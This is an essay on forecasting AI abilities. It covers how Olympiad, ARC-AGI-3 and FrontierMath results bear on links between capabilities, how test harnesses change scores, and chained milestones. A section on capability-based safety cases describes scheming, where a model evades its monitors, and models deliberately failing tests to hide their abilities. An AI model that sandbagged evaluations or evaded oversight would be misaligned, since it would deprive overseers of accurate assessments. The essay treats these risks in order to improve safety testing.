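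AI systems reached silver-medal standard in July 2024 and gold in July 2025. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42. *Hurtling through 2026* says that all the gold-medal models failed problem 6. So Christiano was right about how the two abilities were connected, though his 8% now looks too low. But one surprising result isn't strong evidence about a forecaster. Yudkowsky had given gold 16%, twice Christiano's probability, which gained him one bit in Christiano's scoring. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, since he had given failure 92% and Yudkowsky 84%.

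Christiano said in advance what he would conclude from a gold medal. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to perhaps 40%. From these numbers we can work out how closely he thought the two were connected:

- chance of gold if transformative AI comes by 2040: 0.08 × 0.40 / 0.25 = 12.8%
- chance of gold if it doesn't: 0.08 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 6.4%

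He thought a gold medal was about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. This modest connection doesn't assume that either requires the other. It also implies that four years without a gold medal should have lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2040 only from 25% to about 24%.

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* said in 2023 that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would have no other fundamental advantage left. A commenter disagreed, expecting systems that would be very good at mathematics but as incompetent as AlphaGo Zero at most real tasks. He added that machines have often acquired skills without the general intelligence those skills seem to require in people.

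The commenter was close to right about the silver medal. Google DeepMind won it with systems built for mathematics, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, general language models that could also write programs and translate text reached the gold-medal standard, which is closer to what the bettor had in mind. But "fundamental" is too vague to test. In the spring of 2026, models still failed almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, and nobody had said beforehand whether such a failure would count.

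### Puzzle games and hard mathematics in 2026

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 that spring was 0.5%. At about the same time, an AI system scored 48% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist weeks. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's games with the standard software and 97.6% on Tier 4.

These results don't establish that the two abilities are independent, although mathematics seems to have arrived several months before the games. The spring scores belong to different systems, so they don't show that any one machine could do the mathematics but not the games. Epoch AI also replaced its problems with a corrected set of 43 in June, so the 48% and the 97.6% come from different tests.

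A better case is GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI released before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Yet the model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If both results are right, a model that could do original mathematics could barely play the benchmark's games.

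Much of that contrast came from the test's harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The score measures efficiency, and the researchers estimate that an average human tester would get about 48%.

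The same thing happened with Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at six levels of reasoning, of which these are four:

| Reasoning level | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A model must write good notes for itself to play well with the standard harness, but not with the other, so the choice of harness changes what the games require. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW had made it too. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

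Even a real gap of several months would not show that the abilities were independent. Suppose a model's general ability completely determines both, and the games require six more points on Epoch AI's overall index than the mathematics does. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the games would arrive about five months later. Two independent abilities could also arrive in the same month by chance, so a single pair of dates is consistent with almost any connection between them.

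Whether the two abilities arrived together also depends on the levels we choose. At 40% on each test, the mathematics came first by several months. At 95%, both arrived with Astra in September, if we accept results from the harness that keeps the reasoning. With the standard harness, no model had reached 95% on the games. Anyone forecasting whether two abilities will arrive together has to specify the levels, the testing conditions and the time span in advance.

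ARC Prize also predicted that even an AI that could finish the games would need far more moves than a person. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The organisation had assumed that a machine could learn to win without learning to explore efficiently. That is true of programs that try everything, but Astra acquired the two abilities together.

### Milestones in a chain

Some forecasters predict the order in which abilities will arrive and estimate the time between them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI could take over all the coding at an AI company and how much longer it would take to automate the research, including choosing which experiments to run.

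The chain combines two kinds of link, a requirement and a cause. AI research involves a lot of programming, so a system that does all of a researcher's work must be able to program. Once machines do the coding, research also goes faster, so the next milestone comes sooner. The causal link could be real even if the requirement were not, because better tools can speed up the search for something that doesn't depend on them.

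Suppose, using invented numbers, that the automated coder has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and that the automated researcher has a 50% chance of arriving by then if the coder has. If the researcher requires the coder, its chance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. But a machine might become excellent at choosing experiments while people still had to check its code. If the researcher has a 10% chance of arriving without the coder, its total chance is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%. A forecast that chains several milestones together can leave out several such routes, which makes the last milestone look less likely than it is.

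Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake by leaving out steps. A system could be very good at coding and at choosing experiments but still fail to notice that a result is wrong, and a forecast that omits this step will be too early. The forecast also depends on what "research" means, since the coder may be nearly sufficient for a well-defined project lasting a few days but far from sufficient for deciding what a whole laboratory should work on.

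Chains still have advantages over a single date for "superintelligence". They show what the forecaster is assuming, and their early milestones can prove the forecast wrong years before the last one is due.

In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), superforecasters gave an 8% chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The estimate apparently rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems do better than human researchers at month-long research projects. So the superforecasters thought this ability would make rapid acceleration more than twice as likely, but far from certain. If one person gave both estimates, they could consistently give the assumption a probability of at most 0.08 / 0.18, or about 44%, because a higher figure would push the overall chance above 8%.

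### Inferring what a model cannot do

Developers and government institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities sometimes argue that a model can't do a dangerous task because it can't do something the task requires. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this reasoning to scheming, in which a model secretly works towards goals that its developers don't want. They argued that a model could do serious harm this way only if it understood its own situation and could get around the people and software monitoring it. The models they tested were not good enough at either to cause concern.

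Suppose a model fails a test for a component that a task is thought to require. If the model can still do the whole task, then either the task doesn't require the component or the model has the component despite failing the test. If testers estimate a 10% chance that the task doesn't require the component and a 5% chance that the model has it, the chance that the model can do the task is at most 15%. This bound holds whether or not the two possibilities are independent, which makes it more reliable than most calculations about AI risk. Its accuracy still depends on the two estimates.

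The second estimate can easily be too low, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows. It scored 7.8% with software that kept deleting its thoughts, so the score was poor evidence that it couldn't learn an unfamiliar environment. A model might also fail on purpose if it could tell it was being tested and had a reason to hide its abilities. Testers can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by trying several kinds of software, training the model briefly on the task, and giving it the tools a real attacker would have.

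The first estimate is harder to improve, because the missing ability can come from somewhere else. A model that can't write convincing German could use a translation program, and one that can't carry out a laboratory procedure could instruct a person who can. The test would then be accurate but irrelevant. Testers therefore have to look for ways to do the task without the component, much as Minsky's builder did with the roof. Security testers, who look for ways to break into systems, may be better at this than benchmark designers.

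Tests of components are still necessary, since nobody can safely let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it succeeds. The argument from a component test to the whole task is strongest when the task contains the component. A model that can't find any flaw in a program can't write an attack that depends on finding a new one. It can still use a flaw that someone else has published, so even in this case the conclusion depends on exactly how the task is worded.

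An argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability also holds only for a limited time. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, so a safety assessment that relied on the first score would have been badly out of date by the end of that period. Developers should therefore base how often they repeat the tests on how fast the component ability is improving, including in their unreleased models.

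### Asking about the connection

Most of these problems come from leaving the connection between abilities unstated. A forecaster can ask about it directly by requesting the probability of each ability by a given date, of both by that date, and of the second assuming machines already have the first. These probabilities must be consistent. If someone gives the first ability 50%, the second 30%, and the second 70% assuming the first, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. That is more than the 30% given to the second ability, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

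The Metaculus question would be more useful with a separate forecast for each of its four tests. Readers could then see whether the combined date was late because forecasters expected machines to lack a broad ability or because they expected machines to struggle with one video game. AI Impacts could ask some researchers in its surveys about both milestones together, and ask anyone who gave a later date for occupations to name an occupation that machines still couldn't do once they could do every task.

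Conditional forecasts are limited because they don't predict what an event would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes them from causal forecasts, which do. Christiano estimated that transformative AI would be more likely if an AI won Olympiad gold, because the win would be a sign of fast progress. But a company that trained a model only on Olympiad problems might win the medal without bringing transformative AI any closer. A conditional forecast is enough for someone who only wants to know what to expect, but someone deciding what to train or forbid needs a causal one.

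AI systems may soon make it much cheaper to get forecasts on such questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems available at the time did significantly worse on them. The experts interviewed thought AI systems were still behind superforecasters on these questions and expected gradual improvement. It would have been natural to assume that a system able to estimate the chance of an event could also estimate it given some other event.
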